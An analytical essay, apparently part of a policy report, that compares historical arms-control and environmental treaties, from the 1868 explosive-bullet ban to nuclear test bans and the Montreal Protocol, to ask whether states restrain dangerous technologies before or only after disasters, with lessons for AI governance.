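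In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, and fallout spread across Europe. The Soviet government tried to hide the accident, and other countries learned of it two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation. Within five months governments had negotiated two binding conventions through the IAEA. One requires countries to warn others of an accident that could affect them, and the other helps countries get help in an emergency.

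The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. One likely reason is that the conventions adopted after Chernobyl had already filled the most obvious gaps in international law. A second disaster of the same kind may therefore lead to less new law than the first, even if it is just as serious.

From these and other cases, The Option Space draws five conditions that make an agreement more likely after a warning shot:

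- A trusted institution already exists that can bring governments together and draft a treaty.
- The cause of the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments have political reasons to cooperate.
- A workable solution is ready.

Chernobyl met all of these conditions, and the existing institution may have mattered most. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, and both sides in the Cold War trusted the agency's experts. Reaching agreement without an existing institution can take much longer. The Law of the Sea convention took nine years to negotiate, though it was a far more complicated treaty. When the ozone hole appeared, an institution and substitutes for the harmful chemicals were also already in place.

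The Three Mile Island accident caused no harm across borders, and the United States could correct the failures by itself. COVID-19 did enormous harm in almost every country, but governments disputed its origin, and tension between the United States and China made cooperation harder. Governments still adopted a binding pandemic agreement in 2025, more than three years after deciding to negotiate one. The agreement has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States is not part of it.

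The Option Space chose cases that were well documented, clearly bounded and often cited in discussions of AI governance, and that differed in how much cooperation followed. This is a sensible way to look for conditions but a poor way to measure how often they matter. Five conditions, each present or absent, give 32 combinations, and the paper compares only a handful of crises. The paper also draws the conditions from the same cases it uses to illustrate them. It calls the result a rough map and not a predictive model.

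Every case in the comparison begins with a crisis, so it cannot show how often governments act without one. It also counts Chernobyl as a warning shot, though by its own account nuclear disasters can hardly get much worse. This means that in its clearest success, governments acted only after a catastrophe.

Treaties are also an incomplete measure of what governments do after a disaster. The Chernobyl conventions do not limit how many reactors a country may build, so they are not restraint in the sense used here. But according to CNAS (2025), an American think tank, statistical analysis links Three Mile Island to a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. After Chernobyl, countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants. Rising costs may explain part of the decline, but Three Mile Island, which produced no treaty, still seems to have restrained nuclear power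 more than the two Chernobyl conventions did. This supports the claim that action follows disaster, but weakens the claim that states give up little.

The Option Space mentions two treaties that came before any disaster, the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty, but expects an AI agreement to be harder because of commercial competition, national security concerns and political polarisation. Sceptics can add that the parties to these treaties gave up little. For instance, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but both superpowers already had ground-based missiles that could reach each other's cities.

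The missile treaty of 1987 is harder for sceptics to explain. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed weapons they valued, even though the nuclear war they feared had not happened. But the treaty came 42 years after Hiroshima and 25 years after the Cuban Missile Crisis, by which time both governments knew the danger was real.

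## The view that early rules matter even when they fail

In *A matter of time*, an article in *International Affairs*, the international relations scholars Percy and Renic (2025) propose judging every early rule both by whether it restrained the weapon and by what later lawmakers built from it. Optimists and sceptics both tend to apply only the first test. By the second, even a rule that states ignored may have been worth making.

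Percy and Renic base this view on how diplomats write law. Negotiators usually reuse old wording, cite principles that governments have already accepted, and compare the new weapon with one that is already illegal. Percy and Renic also think that governments rarely deregulate a weapon once they have begun to regulate it, and that an early rule exerts a "gravitational pull" on similar weapons that appear later.

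This partly answers David Collingridge's old objection that people can control a technology in its early stages, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Renic discussed that objection in a 2019 post for the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Percy and Renic accept that early lawmakers will often guess wrong about how a weapon will develop, but they think this matters less if others can correct the rule later.

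They count a rule as early if states adopt it before the weapon exists or before armies have used it extensively. This is a looser test than requiring that the weapon has not yet hurt anyone, but they still found surprisingly few cases. Two of the three they studied cover enough time to show what later lawmakers did with an early rule.

### From explosive bullets to expanding bullets

In 1863 the Russian army introduced a rifle bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, so that marksmen could blow up enemy ammunition wagons. By 1867 the army had a version that also exploded in soft tissue. An ordinary bullet was usually enough to put a soldier out of the fight, so the explosion added little except pain and a greater chance of death. In 1868 Tsar Alexander II proposed a ban, and the European powers sent delegates to St Petersburg.

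Britain came reluctantly, because it had a smaller army than the other great powers and relied on technology to compensate. Its diplomats were willing to give up explosive bullets but opposed any general rule on new weapons, because nobody could guess what the next ones would be. Prussia wanted a broader rule. The delegates finally banned explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, a limit they chose to separate rifle bullets from artillery shells.

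The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* states in its preamble that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that weapons which "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men" go beyond that aim. It also left room for further agreements as science improved weapons. But Britain signed only after the delegates added a clause limiting the ban to wars among the parties. Nineteen states eventually joined, nearly all of them European, so their armies could still fire explosive bullets at most of the people they fought in Africa and Asia.

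Thirty years later the British were fighting colonial wars with a new rifle that made small wounds, which rarely killed at once. A factory at Dum Dum, outside Calcutta, began making a bullet that expanded inside the body. British forces used expanding bullets on India's north-west frontier and, in 1898, in Sudan. Chas (2026), in *Against the laws of humanity*, quotes a surgeon who found that an ordinary-looking entry wound could lead to a much larger cavity, with the ends of broken bone sticking into it.

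Members of Parliament asked in 1898 whether the new bullet was legal. The government replied that the 1868 St Petersburg ban did not cover it because it did not explode, but had more trouble explaining how it fit the spirit of that ban. At the Hague peace conference the next year, the British delegate Sir John Ardagh argued that armies did not need such bullets in "civilized" wars but did need them against a "savage", who would keep charging after two or three hits. The conference banned them anyway. Its *Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets* opens by invoking the sentiments of the St Petersburg ban and copies that ban's exemption for wars with countries that had not joined. Britain did not join the new ban until 30 August 1907, through the *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague*. Percy and Renic attribute the change to Britain's concern about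 its reputation.

The other governments had mixed motives. British commentators complained that rivals wanted to deprive Britain of a useful weapon, and Percy and Renic find some evidence for this. This complicates Royse's rule that states restrict only ineffective weapons. If a weapon mainly benefits one country, every other country has a reason to support a ban because the weapon is useful.

The ban on expanding bullets has lasted. Coupland and Loye, in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning Expanding Bullets*, knew of alleged violations but no proven ones. Percy and Renic trace a later ban, on weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, to the same series of rules. Governments had also raised their standards, since armies before the middle of the nineteenth century fired soft lead bullets, which, as the European army commanders' organisation Finabel (2026) points out, also tended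 to expand on impact.

The 1868 rule has held up less well than the rule it inspired. Percy and Renic write that the ban on explosive bullets has gone mostly unchallenged, but Trobec (2026), in *Old Laws, New Bullets*, describes a long retreat from it. Since the First World War, armies have adopted many explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams, from aircraft ammunition to 40-millimetre grenades, and other states have hardly protested. Many lawyers now read the ban as covering only explosive bullets meant for use against people. The exact limit the delegates agreed on has therefore lost most of its force, though their preamble still shapes the law. This history fits Percy and Renic's theory better than their own account of the ban does.

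It is also doubtful how early either rule was. In 2018 Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, praised the 1868 ban for outlawing a weapon before anyone had used it. But Trobec mentions that an explosive bullet designed by a British officer, Major Fosbery, was in use from 1863 for judging distances in steep mountains. Fosbery thought it also had a "strong moral effect" on an enemy. In a seminar at the University of Oxford, Renic distinguished rules that precede a weapon's first use from rules that states make while it is new but not yet widespread. The 1899 ban was a fairly prompt reaction, but it clearly came after the first harm, since British troops had already shot people with expanding bullets in India and Sudan.

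### Bombs from balloons

The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons was to last only five years. It also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", as quoted in Putney's *Declarations Of The Peace Conference At The Hague*, so it could have applied to aeroplanes, which did not yet exist. The delegates objected to balloons because nobody could aim from them, and they expected a more accurate airship before long. Britain refused to ratify the ban.

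By 1907 governments had a better idea of who would gain from air power. France, Germany and Italy were ahead in aviation and opposed renewing the ban. Britain now supported it, because aircraft might threaten the supremacy of its navy. Too few states ratified the renewal for it to matter. The delegates also amended the rules of land warfare, which already protected undefended towns, to forbid bombarding them "by whatever means". This was the first rule covering aircraft that had no time limit, but it arguably left any defended city open to attack.

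In November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire, an Italian pilot in Libya carried out the first successful bombing from an aeroplane. By the end of the First World War all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

Governments kept trying to write rules. The unratified rules of 1923 would have banned bombing intended to terrorise civilians. At the disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934, the United States proposed abolishing bombers altogether. Other delegations rejected the plan, partly because they feared that countries could use civilian aircraft for military purposes. When the Second World War began, governments promised not to aim at civilians, but then bombed cities on an enormous scale. States did not formally agree on rules for attacking land targets from the air until 1977, in a protocol to the Geneva Conventions, 78 years after the balloon ban and 66 years after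 the first bomb fell from an aeroplane.

Percy and Renic accept that these efforts fell "tragically short" for most of the century, but they find traces of them throughout. When France first bombed German factories on a large scale in 1915, it justified the raid by saying that the factories made poison gas. A government that offers such an excuse is admitting that there is a standard to meet, though the excuses did not protect the people being bombed. The League of Nations cited the 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s. In 1963 a Tokyo court, ruling on the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, treated the same rules as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

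It is harder to show that the early rules led to the 1977 protocol. After the Second World War, governments had plenty of reason to write rules about bombing, and they might well have done so without the earlier rules on balloons. Percy and Renic show that lawmakers kept returning to the earlier texts, but not what would have happened without them. Their method also makes failure hard to detect. They hold that nobody can judge an early rule in the short term, but over a century almost any rule will be followed by a later one that draws on it.

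Better technology may explain some of the later restraint. Wrage, in *Compliance with Aerial Bombing Norms*, argues that air forces observed the norms better between 1990 and 2004 than in the Second World War because they had precision weapons. In 1941 crews struggled to find and hit a whole city, whereas a modern crew can aim at a single window. If Wrage is right, states began to obey the rules once doing so required little sacrifice. Yet Boillot (2025), in *Ending the Normalisation of Civilian Harm from Explosive Weapons*, reports that bombing and shelling in towns and cities still kill and injure very large numbers of civilians each year.

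### Borrowed outrage

People who want to ban a weapon usually show what it has done to its victims. They can't do that before anyone has used it, so governments can call the danger hypothetical. At The Hague in 1899, the American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan refused to condemn poison gas shells because nobody had developed them yet, so nobody could prove they were cruel.

Percy and Renic explain that campaigners look for a weapon that people already find repellent, preferably an illegal one, and argue that the new weapon would injure people in the same way. If the comparison is convincing, people's disgust carries over to the new weapon, and so does the legal principle behind the old ban. The political scientist Richard Price calls this "grafting". Opponents of expanding bullets compared them to explosive bullets, and in the 1990s the Red Cross compared blinding lasers to the gas that had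 blinded soldiers in the First World War.

This is the most persuasive part of the theory because it explains how even a weak rule can help. Each ban gives later campaigners another weapon to compare new dangers to. But the comparison works only if the new danger is similar enough to the old one, and lawmakers must also be able to define what they are banning. The delegates of 1899 could define an expanding bullet by whether its casing covered the core. The Hoover Institution, an American policy institute, lists the lack of a clear definition as the first obstacle to regulating military AI.

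Campaigners can also start too early. Renic thinks the best time to control autonomous weapons is when people expect a battle-ready version soon. This narrows his case for acting early, since a government that waits until then may find that its armed forces already want the weapon.

### How long later rules can take

The bombing of cities was terrible, but people survived it and could write better rules afterwards. That would not be possible if the first large-scale harm were irreversible. Suppose that an irreversible disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year until states have an effective rule. If they take t years to get one, the chance that the disaster happens first is 1 − 0.99^t. The 1 percent and the 5 percent in the last column are invented, but the delays are those of the two histories.

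| Time until an effective rule | Disaster first, at 1% a year | Disaster first, at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 31 years (explosive to expanding bullets) | 27% | 80% |
| 78 years (balloon ban to the 1977 protocol) | 54% | 98% |

Percy and Renic studied battlefield weapons, which cause harm repeatedly, so lawmakers can learn from one war before the next. Their argument applies fairly well to uses of AI that injure some people at a time, but it is much less useful against the single superintelligence that Scher and colleagues fear.

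Early work could still save time in such a case, even if governments rejected it at first. After a warning shot, an old draft treaty might supply the ready solution that The Option Space considers important. But a weak rule can take the place of a strong one. Percy and Renic cite the political scientist Giovanni Mantilla, who found that states sometimes create "face-saving institutions" to draw attention away from more demanding cooperation. Percy and Renic reply that even these compromises may become useful later, but their reply again assumes there is plenty of time.

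### Whether rules survive

Later lawmakers can build on an early rule only if it still exists. Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, argue that norms usually survive. They examined four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying, including those against torture and unrestricted submarine warfare, and concluded that states had modified or replaced them. They use "die" to mean "cease to exist in any form", and do not accept widespread violation as proof that a norm has died.

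It is not surprising that few norms die under such a strict definition. Scharre and Lamberth count the limits on submarine warfare as a failure, while Percy and Sandholtz count the same norm as alive. Both can be right, but the norm protected merchant sailors only when submarines complied with it.

Panke and Petersohn (2016) think that norms sometimes die. In *Norm challenges and norm death*, they argue from six cases that when a norm's opponents are stronger than its defenders, the outcome depends on how precise the norm is and how stable its surroundings are. States can reinterpret a vague norm so that it forbids less, but they cannot do that with a precise one, so they abolish it if circumstances change.

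Their account fits recent events in Europe. The treaties on anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) ban whole categories of weapon, which leaves governments little to reinterpret. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025, becoming the first state to withdraw from a humanitarian arms control treaty, according to SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons*. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty on 27 December 2025, and Finland and Poland had also left by 20 February 2026. All five countries border Russia, and they cited its war in Ukraine as the reason.

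The withdrawals count against the idea that states rarely deregulate a weapon once they have regulated it. Five governments did so as soon as they thought they might need mines to stop an invasion. Percy and Renic concede in a footnote that rules can also unravel, citing nuclear arms control. But the landmine treaty was not an early rule, so the withdrawals do not test early rules directly. They also do not prove that either norm has collapsed, since most parties have stayed and the five countries gave formal notice instead of breaking the rules in secret.

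## Did the harm come first? Nuclear test bans and the ozone treaty

The nuclear test bans and the Montreal Protocol are good cases for testing how soon states act, because both are documented well enough to compare the date of the harm with the date of the restraint.

### Bravo and the fallout

A ban on nuclear tests can prevent two kinds of harm. Tests in the open air scatter radioactive dust, or fallout, which can reach people thousands of kilometres away. Tests also help states develop new warheads, which feeds an arms race that could end in nuclear war.

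Fallout and nuclear attack both first did harm in 1945. In July, fallout from the first nuclear test, in New Mexico, burned the hides of cattle grazing downwind, though the public heard almost nothing about it. Three weeks later the United States bombed Hiroshima and then Nagasaki, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year.

That changed on 1 March 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb code-named Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb, because one form of lithium that they had assumed would stay inert added fuel to the reaction. Fallout drifted east onto inhabited atolls, and the American authorities took about two days to start evacuating people. Islanders on Rongelap suffered burns and lost their hair, and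 many who were children at the time later developed thyroid tumours.

The ash also fell on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the zone the United States had told ships to avoid. All 23 crew members got radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Radioactive tuna turned up in Japanese markets, and about 30 million people in Japan signed a petition against hydrogen bombs. A month after the test, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

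Scientists then found that fallout was reaching people everywhere. One of its ingredients, strontium-90, settles on grass that cows eat. Because it behaves like calcium, children who drink the cows' milk absorb it into their bones and teeth. Volunteers in St Louis, Missouri, collected baby teeth to measure it, and in 1961 Louise Reiss reported in *Science* that the amount had risen among children born in the early 1950s. The measurements showed that tests in remote places were contaminating families in the countries that carried them out, although nobody could identify a particular child whom the strontium had made ill.

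### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a complete test ban in 1958, and that November they stopped testing while they talked. The moratorium had no verification system. It ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States soon followed. Tests in 1961 and 1962, including a Soviet bomb of about 50 megatons, released more than half the explosive power of all atmospheric nuclear tests ever held.

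The negotiators could not agree on how to detect secret underground tests. A test in the open air is hard to hide. Aircraft can collect its debris far away, which is how the United States discovered the first Soviet bomb in 1949, and other instruments pick up the flash and the pressure wave. An underground test may release no debris, and its tremor can look like a small earthquake. In 1958, experts from both blocs designed a network of about 170 monitoring posts on land, which they thought could identify most explosions above 5 kilotons. New data from American tests soon suggested that they had been too confident. American physicists also worked out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity.

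The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, while the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The two sides were even further apart than this, because they had not agreed on how large an area the inspectors could search or what they could do there. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought the inspectors would be spies. This is the inspection problem that Coe and Vaynman describe.

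A ban that covered only the atmosphere, space and the sea avoided the problem, since each side could check the other with its own instruments. President Eisenhower had suggested an atmospheric ban in 1959. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a draft treaty for such a ban, which the Soviet Union rejected. The Cuban Missile Crisis followed in October. In June 1963 Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not test there either. Khrushchev accepted a partial ban in July, and negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in under two weeks.

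This sequence supports Lewis's view that the Cuban crisis led to arms agreements. But diplomats had already drafted the treaty before the crisis, which probably made both leaders more willing to sign it. They also had other reasons to sign. The Soviet Union was quarrelling with China, which did not yet have the bomb and stood to lose from a ban, and both superpowers had just finished the largest series of tests in history.

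The 1963 treaty also had a very simple rule, which in effect allowed nuclear tests only underground. Scharre and Lamberth find that agreements work better when they draw a clear line that everyone understands, and that ambiguous ones risk escalation to widespread use.

### What happened after 1963

The three original parties stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China refused to join, and France continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and China until 1980, but these were much smaller in total. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts a year, roughly a twentieth of the natural background, and had fallen to about 0.005 by 2000.

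The number of tests did not fall after the treaty. States had carried out about 600 by the end of 1963 and have carried out more than 1,400 since, most of them underground. American military leaders had supported the treaty on condition that the government keep up a vigorous underground programme. The world's stock of nuclear warheads roughly doubled between 1963 and 1986, to about 70,000. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did very little to slow the arms race, which fits the sceptics' view that states give up what they can spare.

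The effect of fallout on health is hard to estimate, because the calculation multiplies tiny doses by billions of people. *Radioactive Heaven and Earth* (1991), a study by an international commission of doctors and scientists, estimated that atmospheric tests would eventually cause about 2.4 million deaths from cancer. This assumes that even the smallest doses do harm in proportion to their size, which nobody has been able to confirm. Even a tenth of that number would exceed most estimates of the deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

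By a rough calculation, the treaty may have prevented about 1.7 million cancer deaths. Tests in 1961 and 1962 released about 130 megatons a year in the atmosphere. If the superpowers had continued at a quarter of that pace for another ten years without a treaty, they would have added about 320 megatons to a historical total of about 440. The calculation scales up the commission's estimate of deaths in proportion to explosive power, which is crude because some bombs produce much more fallout per megaton than others.

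Even so, the treaty cut short large-scale harm from fallout rather than preventing it. It came 18 years after the first fallout and nine years after Bravo, when over 90 percent of the explosive power of all atmospheric tests had already been released. It did come before a general nuclear war, but the superpowers kept developing and building weapons, so it deserves little direct credit for preventing one.

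### The 1996 treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 extended the ban to nuclear explosions everywhere, including underground. By then a ban was much easier to verify. The treaty set up a global network of instruments that measure tremors and sound waves and sample the air for radioactive particles. In 2006 this network detected North Korea's first test, even though the explosion was smaller than a kiloton.

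The treaty still failed to get the unanimous support it needed at the Geneva disarmament conference, according to *30 years later* (2026), by a campaigner at IPPNW, an international association of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons. The treaty's supporters then took it to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September 1996.

Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. It can take effect only when 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors in the 1990s, have ratified it. Nine ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position. The negotiators wanted to bind every country capable of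 building a bomb, but the rule they chose allows any one of the 44 to keep the treaty from taking effect.

Nuclear testing has nearly stopped. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. India and Pakistan each held a short series in 1998, and since then only North Korea has tested, most recently in 2017. Three of the five established nuclear powers had stopped before negotiations on the 1996 test ban treaty began, and India and Pakistan have gone 28 years without testing, though neither has signed the treaty. Countries seem to have stopped more through their own decisions, backed by a tacit understanding, than because of a treaty. The United States and Russia also gave up less than a country with few tests would, since they had the results of more than 1,700 tests between them and were learning to simulate explosions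 on computers.

The understanding is now under strain. According to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026), the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. President Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which they deny. IPPNW maintains that every signatory is complying with the treaty. Such disputes are hard to settle because the smallest explosions are the hardest to detect, and the treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until it enters into force.

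In August 2026 Tonga ratified the treaty, completing ratification across the Pacific, where the United States, Britain and France had all tested bombs. But The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) also describes funding problems that threaten the monitoring network. In November the head of the treaty's organisation, Robert Floyd, warned that a new test by any country could lead others to test too, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026). No country is known to have carried out an explosive test since 2017, but this restraint depends on each nuclear power's belief that the others will continue it.

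### A theory about spray cans

The Montreal Protocol mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which chemists developed around 1930 as a safe alternative to the toxic and flammable gases then used in refrigerators. CFCs are not flammable or poisonous, and they hardly react with anything, so manufacturers later also used them in spray cans and foams and as solvents.

The same stability lets them survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. There ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a free oxygen atom and can attack again:

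Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The loss matters because ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. Many consumers still stopped buying CFC spray cans, and by 1980 the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had banned most of them. These bans are a clear example of governments acting on a prediction. They were also cheap, because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or to pumps, some of which cost less. The European Community, whose companies were large exporters, agreed only to cut the use of CFCs in spray cans by 30 percent. Other uses of CFCs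 kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again.

Modern models suggest that the damage began long before the theory. In *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) asked when scientists could have detected the loss if today's satellites had existed in 1950. They ran a climate model 16 times from slightly different starting conditions to separate the effect of the chemicals from natural variation. The loss would have been detectable by 1957, high above the tropics. Its main cause there was carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent in wide use since the 1930s, rather than CFCs. Over Antarctica, the loss would have been detectable by 1976.

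This makes it difficult to say when the first harm happened. Ozone was lost in the 1950s, but only at high altitudes, and Guan and colleagues found that the loss was too small to stand out in the total amount of ozone overhead, which determines how much ultraviolet light reaches the ground. It probably hurt hardly anyone. Governments in the 1970s also knew of no damage, so they could not have been responding to any.

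### Was the protocol precautionary?

Governments moved slowly while the harm was still only predicted, partly because the predictions seemed to be getting less alarming. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer. By 1984 its estimate was 2 to 4 percent. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and to sharing information but did not require them to cut CFCs.

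Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1970s. No model had predicted this. Scientists proposed several explanations, including chlorine, the solar cycle and changes in the winds.

| Date | State of knowledge | Action by governments |
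|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Theory published, no loss observed | None |
| 1978–1980 | Still no loss observed | A few countries ban most CFC spray cans |
| March 1985 | Models predict modest losses | Vienna Convention, without cuts |
| May 1985 | Antarctic ozone hole reported, cause unknown | Talks on cuts begin in late 1986 |
| September 1987 | Cause still in dispute | Montreal Protocol, to halve CFC production and use by 1999 |
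| March 1988 | Strong evidence that chlorine is the cause | Pressure for a full phase-out grows |
| June 1990 | Cause widely accepted | Parties agree to end CFC production by 2000 |
| November 1992 | Further losses found outside Antarctica | Rich countries move the deadline to 1996 |

Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the Montreal Protocol was a precautionary treaty. By his account, the negotiators deliberately left the ozone hole out of their discussions because nobody could explain it, and relied on models that predicted gradual, global ozone loss. The political scientist Karen Litfin replied in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole shaped the talks even though it was not formally on the agenda, because it made people far less willing to gamble on the models being right.

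Both accounts fit the dates. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted international limits before anyone knew of the ozone hole, so it cannot explain their position. It better explains why others gave way. The European Community opposed cuts in March 1985 and accepted them in September 1987, and news of the hole was the most dramatic event in between. But the United States was also putting pressure on the Europeans, and Congress was considering trade restrictions on countries that did not control CFCs.

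The proof came barely in time for the signing. In August and September 1987, a NASA research plane flew from southern Chile into the hole and measured chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above. Where chlorine monoxide rose, ozone fell sharply. According to NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, a ring of wind around Antarctica traps very cold air, in which clouds form. Reactions involving the cloud particles allow chlorine and bromine to destroy ozone much faster than usual.

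The cuts agreed in 1987 would not have saved the ozone layer. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so chlorine would have kept building up in the stratosphere if the world had only halved production. Only a full phase-out could reverse the damage. Governments had signed the 1987 treaty as a precaution, and it was too weak but easy to strengthen. They agreed to the phase-out three years later because scientists had by then established the cause. The ozone treaty supports the case for early rules better than the histories of balloons and bullets do, because the stronger rule came quickly and through the same treaty.

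### Why countries and companies agreed

In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over the following century and beyond. The agency put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion even if the United States made the same cuts alone, so the country had no incentive to cheat. These figures depend on how one values lives far in the future, but even if the agency had overestimated the benefits fiftyfold, they would still exceed the costs.

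But cuts by one country could not solve the problem. The agency projected that the world would lose about 16 percent of its ozone by 2050 without any controls, about 10 percent if only the United States made the cuts, and about 2 percent if nearly every country joined.

The producers' interests changed during the 1980s. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had stopped most of its research on substitutes at the start of the decade, when regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it told the US government that substitutes could be ready in about five years if the market would pay for them, and it came out in favour of international limits. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. The substitutes were more expensive and harder to make, so a ban would create a market in which large chemical companies had an advantage. DuPont also feared that the United States would regulate alone and leave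 its foreign rivals unregulated. It committed to stopping CFC production only in March 1988, when a NASA-led panel reported its findings on the cause of the ozone losses. Companies developed substitutes in earnest only once they expected a treaty, so the prospect of a treaty helped produce the substitutes that helped make it possible.

Other countries had more reason to stay out and let the rest pay for the cuts. The protocol discouraged this by barring parties from buying the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty and, after a few years, from selling to them. Suppose a country would save 4 units by staying out, and its trade in these chemicals with the rest of the world is worth 10. If the parties make up 30 percent of the world market, it would lose 3 units of trade, so it stays out. At 50 percent it would lose 5, so it joins, and the next country then has more trade to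 lose by staying out.

Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply. China and India still refused to join, because they expected to need a lot of refrigerators and had not caused the problem. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. According to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, the parties agreed in November 2026 on a budget of $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it left over from earlier years.

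The negotiators also expected to be wrong about the science, so they planned for changes. Panels of experts review the evidence at least every four years. The parties can then vote to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the result binds all of them without each country having to ratify it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

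The most recent major amendment deals with a side effect of the treaty. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs because they do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce them. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that world HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will prevent 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

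### Compliance and recovery

Every country has ratified the protocol, and the Ozone Secretariat says 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out so far. Few agreements have been followed so closely by so many countries.

There have been violations. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11, which should have been close to zero, had been rising for several years. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Independent scientists were able to detect the violation, which the parties' official reports did not show, because the gas mixes into the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it. Fallout from open-air nuclear tests can be detected in a similar way.

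A similar gap exists now for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that escapes during the manufacture of other chemicals. The atmosphere contains more of it than countries' reported emissions account for. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily. They also discussed new monitoring stations, especially in the global South, but could not agree on how to run them.

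A larger problem is that the protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for other products. Negotiators allowed this because they assumed that only about 0.5 percent would leak and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, put the leakage at about 3.6 percent. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. If nothing changes, Reimann and colleagues expect the ozone layer in the middle latitudes to recover about seven years later than it otherwise would.

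The ozone layer is recovering slowly. If countries keep their current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next assessment's full report is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

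The size of the ozone hole in any one year is weak evidence of the trend. The United Nations' weather agency ranked the 2025 hole among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records, with an average area of about 25 million square kilometres during its peak season. NOAA attributes the large 2026 hole to an unusually strong ring of wind around Antarctica, and reports that it would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had held as much ozone-depleting material as in 2000.

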